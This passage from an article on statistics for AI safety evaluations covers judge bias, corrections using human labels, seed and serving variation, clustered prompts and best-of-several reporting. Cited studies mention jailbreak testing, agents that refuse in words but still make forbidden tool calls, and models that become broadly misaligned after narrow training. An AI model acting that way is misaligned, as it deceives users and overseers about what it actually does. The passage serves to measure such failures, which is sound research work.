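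Yes-or-no labels, which most harm evaluations use, did better. Higher agreement reduced the type I error (false positive) rate, but the rate was still about 37% for a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). Because Arawjo deliberately included severe biases, this result shows that false positives can be common even at a kappa of 0.81, but it doesn't estimate how many published results are wrong.

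Arawjo took 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics that had received similar average scores from trained raters (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models then scored the same essays. Its agreement with the raters was 0.66, which counts as substantial, but a test on its scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019) because the panel had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low.

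Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the same problem on a larger scale. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's. They compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with the smallest. If conclusions had been chosen at random, about 63% would have been wrong.

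Missed effects were more common than false positives. But for 94% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. The error rate was highest near the significance threshold, where it approached 70%, and the hypothetical example's p-value of 0.034 is in that region.

Some of those errors do not come from the judges, because Baumann and colleagues treat the test on human labels as the correct answer, and that test is also subject to chance. The tasks also involved political texts and tweets, not harmful responses. Error rates ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology, and it is unknown where labeling harm would fall in that range.

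### Correcting the judge with human labels

Evaluators don't have to choose between trusting a judge and labeling everything by hand. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it:

corrected drop = judge's drop on all requests + average of (human drop − judge's drop) on the labeled requests

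In the invented example, suppose people label both responses to 100 of the 400 requests, chosen at random. For 12 of these requests, they disagree with the judge about one of the two responses. The human labels make the mitigation look worse in eight of these cases and better in four. The average correction is −4 points, which reduces the drop from 4.5 points to 0.5.

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 100 requests, so the margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 7. This wider margin is the main difference from simply subtracting the judge's estimated bias, which would leave the interval as narrow as if 400 requests had human labels.

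Arawjo built corrected versions of nine common tests and tried each on 2,046 simulated scenarios with no real effect. Their type I error rates stayed close to 5%. In the essay example, the corrected test gave p = 0.31, which removed the false finding. The correction can also recover effects that a judge hides. In a simulated study of a prompt for plainer writing, scores from a judge biased toward long answers showed no improvement, but the corrected estimate showed a clear one.

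How much the judge contributes depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones:

effective number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of requests that people labeled and N is the total. If ρ² is 0.4, which Arawjo suggests as a minimum, the 100 labeled requests in the example are worth about 143. The 400 automated labels have added the equivalent of 43 human ones, which is useful but far from 400. Below a ρ² of about 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge not worth using.

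Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections, which brought the false positive rate down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is because a corrected test has roughly the power of a modestly larger human sample, so researchers used to thousands of automated labels will no longer be able to detect many of their effects. With just 100 human labels and no automated ones, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and automated labels without a correction.

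The method also has conditions that are easy to break. People must label a random sample, not the responses that looked doubtful, and for a paired comparison they must label both responses to each request. The evaluator can't use the same labels to improve the judge's prompt, because they would then overstate the judge's accuracy. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 labeled items per condition, and its recommended minimum is 30. The human labels must also be good, which is difficult when people disagree about what counts as harmful.

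For safety evaluations, the worst limitation is probably that harmful responses are rare. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% and the judge misses half of the harmful responses. It then mislabels 1% of all responses, and a random sample of 30 will contain no mistakes 74% of the time. In those cases the correction would be zero, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two imaginary errors to the labeled data, one in each direction. That prevents false certainty, but finding the missed harm would still require more human labels, in the hundreds or thousands.

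### A reduction that chance can't explain

One developer reported on an online forum that a short text, which reorganizes how a model reasons, cut Mistral 7B's harmful responses to the 400 HarmBench requests from a little over half to under 2% without any retraining. That change is more than 13 standard errors from zero, so a p-value isn't needed to rule out chance, and the false positive risk is negligible under any reasonable prior.

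A skeptical reader would have other doubts, which scoring another 4,000 harmful requests with the same judge would not resolve. Almost every response in the new condition included notes about the principles the model had considered, and a judge may be more lenient toward a response that opens with ethical reflection. The model may also have started refusing harmless requests or rambling. The developer may have adjusted the text while looking at results on the same 400 requests. A person could resolve much of this in an afternoon by reading 100 responses from each condition without knowing which was which, and by giving the model some harmless requests.

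### Why error bars are still needed

Evaluators still need to report uncertainty, and the critics quoted here don't claim otherwise. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a hypothesis test as the minimum for any claim that goes beyond the cases tested. Beyer and colleagues support calls for error bars and point out that a rate of 50% on 150 requests has an interval from about 42% to 58%. Arawjo thinks that reporting no uncertainty at all is too risky to defend.

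The second half of the comparison of o1 and Claude supports them. The original paper also claimed that o1 refused fewer harmless requests. On a public set of 250 such requests, o1 responded correctly to 92.8% and Claude to 88.8%. Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.12, so the problem here is simply that the test was too small.

Estimates of judge error also need intervals. Afrasyab's first judge caught all six unsafe answers, but the interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%. Someone who rejects a significance test because the judge might be biased, then declares the judge sound after checking a handful of responses, still has a statistical problem, now in the estimate of judge error.

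Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small test sets let university researchers try ideas cheaply and are good enough when the effect is large. Automated judges are imperfect, but nothing else works at this scale, and they have been improving. Other areas of machine learning have made rapid progress with flawed measures. These are decent reasons to keep doing such research, but they give much weaker support to a particular claim that harm fell by 4.5 points.

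Whether chance or measurement error is the larger problem depends mostly on the size of the test. In the invented example, the margin of error from chance is about 4 points with 400 requests and would be less than 1 point with 10,000, but a judge that shifts the result by 4.5 points does so at any test size. A developer with thousands of prompts should therefore spend the next hour checking labels. The Enmo Safety comparison used only 25 items per benchmark, so chance would make the result uninformative even with a perfect judge.

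## What a single run leaves out

If the evaluator in the invented example gave the same 400 requests to the same two versions of the model tomorrow, the changed labels would almost certainly not split 45 to 27 again. Most evaluators run a test once, and people disagree about how much that matters. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "run", which can mean new responses, new labels on the old responses, or a newly trained model. A single run fixes at least five things:

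| What a single run fixes | How to see it vary | Included in the usual standard error? |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled responses | Sample new ones from the same model | Yes |
| The judge's labels | Judge the same responses again | Random slips, but not a consistent bias |
| Hardware effects | Repeat with random sampling switched off | Mostly |
| The training seed | Train the model again | No |
| The date of a hosted model | Repeat months later | No |

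Hardware matters because chips may round numbers slightly differently each time, which can change which word a model produces. The training seed is a number that sets random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, where the company can change the software without renaming the model.

Random word choices affect each response separately, so their effects partly cancel out over 400 requests, and McNemar's test accounts for them. But a training seed or a server update can shift all the responses in the same direction, and the 800 labels would not show it.

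### How often labels change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across its 20 responses.

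The share of unstable requests sounds worse than it is, because one deviating label out of 20 is enough for a request to count as unstable. A request that gets a different label only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of being counted. Some label changes are between refusal and partial help. With yes-or-no labels, the average share of unstable requests falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as harmful, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

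For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often the label of a single response matches the majority label of five responses. The two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high because the single response is one of the five.

Instability varied by topic. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable by a stricter standard (fewer than 16 of 20 labels agreeing), compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. An evaluator whose test set has no copyright requests should expect fewer changes.

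Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests changed label. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%, probably because of rounding on the chips. The judge also gave different labels to identical texts for 9 of the 154 requests on which Qwen 2.5 had repeated itself exactly. If the judge was as inconsistent on the other 722 requests, its inconsistency alone would have produced about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

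### Why the average moves less

From one run to the next, labels can change on many requests while the harm rate barely changes. The mixed model fitted to the invented example let the risk vary smoothly across requests, but a simpler version makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose 20 of the 400 requests (5%) always get a harmful response, 80 (20%) do half the time, and the other 300 never do. The expected harm rate is again 15%.

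If the evaluator samples the responses twice, about 40 requests, or 10% of the test set, will change label. But about 20 will change in each direction, so the harm rate typically moves by only 1.6 points.

Sampling more responses per request reduces this noise. Miller splits the variance of a score into differences between prompts and randomness in the responses to the same prompt, and only the randomness shrinks with more responses. In the crude example, those two parts are 0.0775 and 0.05. With K responses per request, averaged before any further calculation,

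standard error = √((0.0775 + 0.05/K) / 400)

An evaluator who makes a claim only about these 400 requests can drop the 0.0775, because the requests are then fixed.

| Standard error of the harm rate on | 1 response per request | 10 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| All similar requests | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| These 400 requests | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |

Collecting ten times as many responses to the same 400 requests adds very little precision to an estimate for all similar requests. Collecting one response to each of 4,000 different requests would reduce the standard error to 0.56 points, but someone would have to write the other 3,600 requests. Resampling helps more when more requests are borderline. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it can remove up to two-thirds of the variance, compared with 39% here.

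Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is good advice for a developer who wants to know which requests lead to unsafe responses, perhaps to list failures to fix. Someone estimating an average harm rate doesn't need each label to reflect the model's typical response to that request, and is usually better off testing more requests than sampling more responses to each.

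Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove most of the noise, unless the model will also be used at that temperature. In the crude example, if a harmful response is slightly less probable than a refusal for each of the 80 borderline requests, temperature 0 could turn all 80 into refusals, and the harm rate would be 5%. If a harmful response is slightly more probable, the rate could be 25%. Either result would look perfectly repeatable. The effect would be less extreme with real responses, which involve hundreds of word choices.

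There is also no standard correction for the change in temperature. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found more harm at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in models based on Llama, but no clear difference in those based on Mistral. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses were less coherent. Evaluators should test at the temperature users will get.

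### When the mitigation is a round of training

A developer who repeats a fine-tune with another seed gets a slightly different model, which may be more or less harmful than the first. A system prompt doesn't vary in this way because its text is the same every time.

Suppose the mitigation in the invented example is a fine-tune, and its true effect varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the 4.5-point drop was 2.12 points. Adding the variation between trainings gives

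√(2.12² + 3²) = 3.67 points

and z falls from 2.12 to about 1.2. The p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.22. With a 50% prior and the bound that assumes symmetric effects, the false positive risk rises from at least 24% to at least about 48%. More prompts can't repair this. With an unlimited number, the standard error would still be 3 points and z would be 1.5.

More prompts can even increase false positives about a training method if the evaluator ignores the training seed. If a method has no effect on average, but individual models end up a few points better or worse, McNemar's test on 400 requests would give a significant result about 26% of the time instead of 5%. On 4,000 requests, it would do so about 67% of the time, because a larger test detects these accidental differences more reliably. Many of the significant results would reflect real differences in the models tested, but not an effect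 of the training method.

The right standard error depends partly on whether the claim is about one model or a training method. A developer who plans to deploy the model they tested can use the usual p-value of 0.034 and ignore the other models they might have trained. Someone who reads that a training method reduces harm and wants to use it on their own model needs the larger standard error. Papers that introduce a method nearly always make this broader claim.

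### How much training varies in practice

The 3 points are invented, and published measurements for safety training seem to be scarce. The most relevant come from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining runs for each, and put each of the 75 models through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

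When the same pretrained model was safety-trained twice, the two resulting models failed on almost the same prompts. Their per-prompt failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811.

But a correlation doesn't show whether one model fails slightly more often than the other on every prompt. When Chang and colleagues compared average failure rates, the order of examples in safety training accounted for 19% of the variance between the 150 models (interval 11% to 37%), the pretraining run for 32%, and the dataset for 49%. With 20 responses to each prompt, random sampling can't explain much of that 19%. Retraining with a new seed appears to raise or lower failure rates on all prompts together, and testing on more prompts doesn't reduce that kind of variation.

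A share of variance doesn't give the size of the effect in points. If the average failure rates of the 150 models had a standard deviation of 7 points, 19% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chang and colleagues have released the models and the judge's labels for each prompt, so other researchers can calculate the actual figure. The main experiment used models with 1 billion parameters, and much larger models may vary less or more.

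Repeating safety training can also change which attack is strongest. HarmBench's jailbreaks use 91 templates, and in 67% of model pairs, the template that worked best on one model was still the best after retraining. A developer who tests a mitigation against the strongest attack on one trained model may therefore not be using the strongest attack on the next.

Fraser and colleagues measured seed variation in the opposite situation, where ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. They fine-tuned two models on general instructions with no harmful content, using five seeds per setting, and tested each result on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A range of 9 points over five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Some of this variation comes from random sampling of the responses,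 and it is the worst case they found, so the assumed 3 points is probably somewhat pessimistic. Even a standard deviation of 1 point would lower the invented example's z to 1.92, just below the threshold.

One training run is enough to detect a large effect. In the same data, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every setting, whichever seed the team used. Seed variation of a few points can hide or create a drop of 4.5 points, but not a change several times that size.

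When a test set is very small, differences between training runs can't be told apart from noise in the evaluation. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes a defense against fine-tuning attacks that remove a model's safety training, and reports results from two full runs of training and evaluation with identical settings. Harm before the attack differed by eight points between the runs. After the attack, one model refused two of ten requests and the other refused four. A model defended with a simpler method refused five, so the simpler method led by either 30 points or 10, depending on the run used for comparison. With only ten requests and randomly sampled responses, a gap between two and four refusals could appear even if the two trained models were identical. The paper names a larger test set and averaging over seeds as the first changes to make.

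### Evidence that repetition changes little

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found much less variation. It compared 33 systems that screen requests and responses for harm or detect attacks, and repeated the content-moderation tests five times for nearly every system. The standard deviation of a system's accuracy was at most 0.74 points. For every system, the limited number of prompts added more uncertainty than the variation between runs. GPT-5.2's detection rate on harmful requests, for example, had a margin of error of 0.6 points from variation between runs and about 1.8 points from the size of the test set.

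The conclusions were just as stable. Waibl and colleagues ran paired tests between the five best systems on each dataset, and each test led to the same conclusion in all five repetitions. They would have reported the same leaders from a single run.

These systems are judges, though, so the team had them judge the same texts repeatedly. Most systems ran at temperature 0, and the test set left out borderline cases, which a judge is most likely to label differently the second time. The result is good evidence that a judge with these settings needs only one pass over clear-cut responses. It provides little evidence about variation in a chatbot that writes a new response each time, and none about variation between training seeds. Waibl and colleagues tested jailbreak detection only once, without setting the temperature, and assumed that the variation was equally small. They acknowledge that it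 may be larger because adversarial prompts are harder to classify.

Their comparison over time is less reassuring. They had tested most of the same systems about six months earlier, under somewhat different settings. On harmful requests, 17 of 22 systems stayed within 2 points of their earlier detection rate. Most of the larger changes came from the team's own scoring and settings, but not all. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 4.3 points for reasons they could not identify. On harmful responses, the detection rate of Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, rose by 7.8 points, most likely because the vendor had updated it. They warn that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack", which is the hardware and software that runs the model.

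A change of 4.3 points is about as large as the whole drop in the invented example, and five repetitions in one week would not have revealed it. If an evaluator measures the harm rate of a hosted model in January, adds a mitigation and measures again in July, the difference may have nothing to do with the mitigation. The same is true if the judge is a hosted model. Evaluators can remedy this with almost no extra effort by sending the requests with and without the mitigation on the same day, in alternating order, and having the judge label all the responses together.

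### Running once and claiming less

Researchers who can do only one run can limit what they claim. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a security layer that checks an AI agent's actions before it takes them. To find out which parts of the layer matter, they ran each of eight versions once on the same 1,167 cases, with a single seed and at temperature 0. They describe the differences only for those cases and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant or would hold with other seeds.

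The warning is an honest way to report one run, but it is in an appendix, and the abstract attributes most of the security gains to one component without repeating it. Some of the comparisons also use very few cases. One benchmark has two groups of 12, so a single case changes a group's attack success rate by 8.3 points. Li and colleagues call the run deterministic because of the temperature setting, but Larsen's results suggest that a repeat might not give identical outputs.

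### What would settle the number of runs

The right number of runs depends on which source of variation is largest and on what the evaluator wants to claim. For a system prompt or a filter that stays the same, one response per request is enough if there are enough requests, since the standard error already includes the randomness in the responses. For a training method, the variation between training runs matters most, and an evaluator can't estimate it from one model.

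The table shows how repeating the training would affect the results for the invented fine-tune, assuming that the average drop stays at 4.5 points and that trainings vary by 3 points. The rest of the uncertainty is assumed to come from the sampled responses, and the evaluator collects new ones from both versions each time. The values in the last column are higher for few trainings because the evaluator has to estimate the variation from those same trainings.

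| Number of trainings | Standard error of the average drop | Drop divided by standard error | Needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 points | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 points | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Fraser and colleagues used five training runs, which would be just too few here; six would be enough. If much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of requests instead, a claim about all similar requests would need more training runs or more requests.

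Few companies will train a leading model six times to test one mitigation. They could repeat the training on smaller models instead and publish the standard deviation between runs, along with the model sizes. If the standard deviation stayed near half a percentage point as the models grew, one run would usually be enough to support a claimed drop of 4.5 points or more. If it stayed near 3 points, readers should treat a 4.5-point drop after a single fine-tune as a result about one model.

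## When test prompts are not independent

The p-value of 0.034 in the invented example is valid only if each of the 400 requests is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the evaluator wrote 40 requests and had a language model phrase each one in ten ways. If the mitigation stops the model from helping with one wording of a phishing request, it will probably stop it from helping with most of the others, so ten improvements may provide little more evidence than one. Whether the result is significant can therefore depend on whether the evaluator counts 400 prompts or 40 requests.

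### Where clusters come from

A cluster is a group of prompts or responses whose results are correlated. Safety test sets contain many clusters, mostly because rewording an old harmful request is faster than writing a new one. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests for side effects of patching a model's internal activations, turns each harmful request into 19 variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.

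If an evaluator puts the same 100 requests into each of nine jailbreak templates, the results may form clusters, both among those that share a request and among those that share a template. A model that starts helping with a harmful plan in its second reply will often continue in its third, so ten turns of one conversation are not ten independent tests. Sampling several responses to one prompt reduces noise, but those responses also form a cluster.

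Pooling results from several models has the same effect. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models gave 41,944 responses to 6,000 prompts, and 1,535 of the responses, from only 509 prompts, were harmful. If the harmful responses had been spread at random across the prompts, about 1,380 prompts would have drawn at least one. The counts imply a correlation of at least 0.3 between two models' labels on the same prompt.

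### The design effect

To see how much clustering matters, give each prompt in the invented example a score of +1 if its label improved, −1 if it got worse and 0 if it stayed the same. Call the variance of these scores σ², and the correlation between two scores in the same cluster ρ. For a cluster of m prompts,

variance of the cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The term mσ² is the variance the sum would have if the m prompts were independent. The other term adds a covariance of ρσ² for every pair of prompts, counting each pair twice. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. If the clusters are independent of each other and equal in size, the variance of the average over all the prompts grows by the same factor, and the standard error grows by its square root.

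With ten wordings per request and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.9 points, z falls from 2.12 to 1.54, and the p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.12. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −1.2 to 10.2 points. With a 50% prior and the bound that assumes symmetric effects, the minimum false positive risk rises from 24% to 41%.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | z | p-value |
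|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 339 | 1.95 | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 276 | 1.76 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.02 is enough to push this result over the threshold, and nobody would notice a correlation that small by reading the labels. Adding more wordings of each request is a poor remedy. At ρ = 0.1, using 100 wordings of each of the 40 requests would produce 4,000 prompts but only as much information as about 367 independent ones, and no number of wordings could raise that figure above 400.

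The ρ in this calculation is the correlation between changes in the labels, which may be much smaller than the correlation between the labels. Ten wordings of a request that the model always refuses have identical labels, but each contributes a change of zero to the comparison. If the mitigation had no effect on any prompt, and the model sampled each response separately, the changes would be due to chance and ρ would be zero. A positive ρ usually means the mitigation works better on some requests than on others, or the judge treats the new responses to some requests differently.

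### Standard errors that allow for clusters

An evaluator can use the labels instead of guessing ρ, by adding up the changes within each cluster before squaring them. In McNemar's test, each of the 72 changed labels contributes 1 to the variance, and z is 18/√72. In the clustered version for equal-sized clusters, a request with six improvements and one deterioration has a net change of 5 and contributes 25. If the squares of the 40 net changes add up to 137, z is 18/√137, or 1.54, as in the table for ρ = 0.1.

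Miller gives a general formula for clustered standard errors, which also covers clusters of different sizes. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error, and if they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. For results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard errors were 1.1 times the ordinary ones on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.9 times on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An evaluator who ignored the clusters in DROP would need nine times as much data to justify the precision claimed. Miller thinks Meta's published intervals for Llama 3 on reading tests are probably too narrow for the same reason.

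The cluster bootstrap resamples whole requests instead of single prompts. For each new sample, the evaluator draws 40 requests at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten wordings of each one. Drawing individual prompts would again treat wordings of the same request as independent.

Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, because they estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters. With only ten clusters, the standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small. A common adjustment is to raise the required ratio of effect to standard error from 1.96 to 2.26 for ten clusters, or to 2.78 for five. For the 40 requests in the example, this only changes the p-value from 0.12 to 0.13. The bootstrap has a further problem. With ten requests, any given request is missing from about 35% of the draws, so if most of the improvement comes from a single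 request, the interval mainly reflects whether that request was drawn.

An exact test is safer with few clusters. The evaluator averages the change within each cluster, then calculates how often an overall change at least as large as the observed one would appear if each cluster's change were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five clusters there are 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The result can't be significant at the 5% level, even if all five clusters improve and each contains a thousand responses.

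### How recent evaluations choose the unit

An AI agent may refuse a request in words but still carry it out through a tool call, such as a database query. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on 42 jailbreak scenarios, each with three different system prompts. A system prompt with extra safety instructions raised the share of interactions without a forbidden tool call from 31% under a neutral prompt to 73% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the study's 18 comparisons between system prompts, 16 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

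Each model answered 42 scenarios 18 times under each system prompt, with three repetitions for every combination of two wordings and three monitoring arrangements. The test treated the resulting 756 responses as independent. The paper gives the sample size as about 252, but its p-values are consistent with a sample of 756. For example, it reports a p-value of 0.007 for Claude's change from 80% to 74% under a third system prompt. With 252 responses, the p-value would be about 0.11.

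Cartagena and Teixeira warn that repeated runs make their standard errors too small. To check how much this matters, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which left about 84 responses for each model and system prompt, and repeated the selection 100 times. Of the 16 significant comparisons, 13 remained significant, including all six between the neutral prompt and the safety instructions. The three that didn't had the smallest effects.

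This check removes the repetitions but leaves some clustering, because the 84 responses still include two wordings of each scenario. In the worst case, all 18 responses to a scenario would agree, leaving only 42 independent observations per system prompt. The improvements for GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 would then still pass the corrected threshold, but those for the other three models would not. This calculation is too strict, partly because the test also doesn't account for every system prompt being used with the same scenarios. A paired test on the 42 scenario averages would fix both problems using all the data, and the large improvements would almost certainly remain significant.

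Waibl and colleagues corrected for clustering in their jailbreak tests of safety filters. One test set contains more than 8,000 attacks, made by disguising ten harmful requests in hundreds of ways each. Its design effect is about 53, so the attacks provide about as much information as 155 independent ones. The other set puts 620 requests into nine kinds of jailbreak each and has a median design effect of 1.8. When the team compared the five filters with the highest detection rates, a test that ignored clustering found all ten pairwise differences significant. When they accounted for clustering, the two smallest differences, 0.9 and 1.3 points, were no longer significant.

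*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how training on narrow bad examples makes models misbehave more broadly, uses the prompt as its unit of analysis throughout. In one measurement, it calculates rates from 670 generations but bases the intervals on only 52 observations, one for each prompt. At a rate of 15%, this gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points instead of 3. The wider margin is deliberately cautious because it assumes the extra generations add no information. The team could not calculate a more exact margin because it had not kept the judgments of individual generations.

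The choice of unit has the largest effect in a study of code security. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that were both functional and secure. In some conditions the models saw security tests in advance, and in others they could revise their code after feedback from failed tests. The 2,705 attempts covered only 31 tasks, with nine or 11 from each of three benchmarks.

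Seeing the tests in advance raised the success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Structured feedback turned 80 failed programs into successful ones and turned no successful programs into failures. If the team had treated every attempt as independent, McNemar's test on this 80 to 0 split would have given a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. The team instead used the task as the unit of analysis, ran an exact test and corrected for multiple comparisons, and the smallest p-value in the study was 0.125.

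Liang and colleagues write that "Thousands of trajectories cannot compensate for a small number of security tasks." They are right. The 80 repairs without a reversal are good evidence that feedback can fix some insecure programs, but they don't establish how often it would do so on new tasks. The gains were large on the first three tasks, which were selected because the models' programs failed or gave the feedback something to act on. The gains were much smaller on 11 tasks chosen without looking at results.

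### A rate per prompt or per response

The meaning of a published harm rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur's interval for Claude 2 treats Anthropic's four bad cases as four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The rate per response depends on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were bad. If one was bad for each prompt, the rate is 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%, with an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%. If all five were bad, the rate is 20 in 1,640, again 1.2%, and the interval must be the wider one based on prompts, because all 20 bad responses came from only four prompts. A developer who switched from the rate per prompt to the rate per response between two model releases could report a harm rate up to five times lower even if the models behaved the same.

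### When the claim covers only the tested prompts

The clustered standard error allows for the chance that the mitigation would have worked differently on another 40 requests. An evaluator could reply that the claim is only about the 400 prompts tested, which corresponds to NIST's benchmark accuracy. The model samples each response separately, so the responses to a fixed set of prompts are independent, and the similarity between the ten wordings of a request adds no uncertainty to the result. The same reasoning applies to hundreds of responses to a single prompt.

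This reply has some statistical support. If the mitigation leaves the probability of harm unchanged on every one of the 400 prompts, McNemar's test is valid even if the prompts closely resemble each other. The p-value of 0.034 is therefore reasonable evidence that the mitigation had some effect on these prompts, provided the test's other assumptions hold. The p-value of 0.12 comes from testing a different null hypothesis, that the mitigation makes no difference on average, although it may help with some kinds of request and hurt with others. The evaluator can reject the first hypothesis but not the second.

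A company that only rechecks known failures can ignore clusters, but a general claim that the mitigation reduces harmful outputs needs the analysis that accounts for them. An evaluator who reports the smaller p-value from the analysis that ignores clusters should have to include "on these 400 prompts" in the headline.

A harder disagreement is over which clusters to use. The 40 requests might come from eight topics, and the mitigation might work on fraud but do nothing about weapons. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new topics has only eight clusters. *Mind the GAP* covers six fields, such as finance and law, and the seven scenarios in each field share tools. The scenario is a sensible unit for a claim about those six fields, but a claim about regulated work in general rests on only six observations. A mixed model can include several levels at once, but it can't make up for having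 only six fields.

### What ρ might be in practice

The correlation of 0.1 in the invented example is a guess, but published design effects can show whether it is plausible. The table gives the correlation implied by each design effect and the average cluster size.

| Prompts that share | Source | Prompts per cluster | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request, in nine kinds of jailbreak | Waibl and colleagues | 9 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
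| A harmful request, in hundreds of disguises | Waibl and colleagues | about 820 | 53 | 0.06 |
| A math problem, in ten languages | Miller | 10 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| A reading passage (RACE-H) | Miller | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| A reading passage (DROP) | Miller | 16 | 9.3 | 0.54 |

The values for reading passages are probably too high, because the number of questions per passage varies and large clusters count for more. The design effect of 53 comes from only ten requests, so it is very uncertain. More importantly, the table describes filters that detect attacks and models that answer exam questions. A comparison before and after a mitigation requires the correlation between changes in harm labels, which the table does not include. That correlation could be close to zero for a mitigation that works equally well on all topics, and much higher for one that targets particular topics.

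A single evaluation can't determine the correlation ρ precisely. With 40 requests, each in ten wordings, and a true ρ of 0.1, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.08. The evaluator could only say that ρ was probably between 0.02 and 0.18, which corresponds to p-values from 0.05 to 0.19. With 400 requests, the margin would shrink to about 0.025.

Developers may already have enough data to calculate ρ for many mitigations and kinds of prompt. Researchers could do the calculation if developers published the label of every response before and after a mitigation, with codes for its original request, template and conversation. If ρ were usually below 0.01 for paraphrases, evaluators could treat ten wordings of a request as nearly independent, and the invented result would stay just under the threshold. If it were usually 0.1 or more, a test set of 400 prompts built from 40 requests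 would be too small to support a claimed drop of 4.5 points.

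## When several variants are tested and the best is reported

Suppose the developer in the invented example had written five system prompts, tested each on the 400 requests and published only the best one, which lowered the harm rate by 4.5 points. The counts for that prompt would be the same as before, and McNemar's test would still give p = 0.034. But that p-value is the probability that one useless prompt would produce a difference at least this large by chance, and the probability that at least one of five would do so is higher.

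If all five prompts have no effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one gives p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The probability that at least one gives p ≤ 0.034 is 16%. Some of these results would be increases in harm, which a developer would be unlikely to report as a success. If we count only reductions, five ineffective prompts have a 12% chance of producing at least one significant result, compared with 2.5% for a single prompt.

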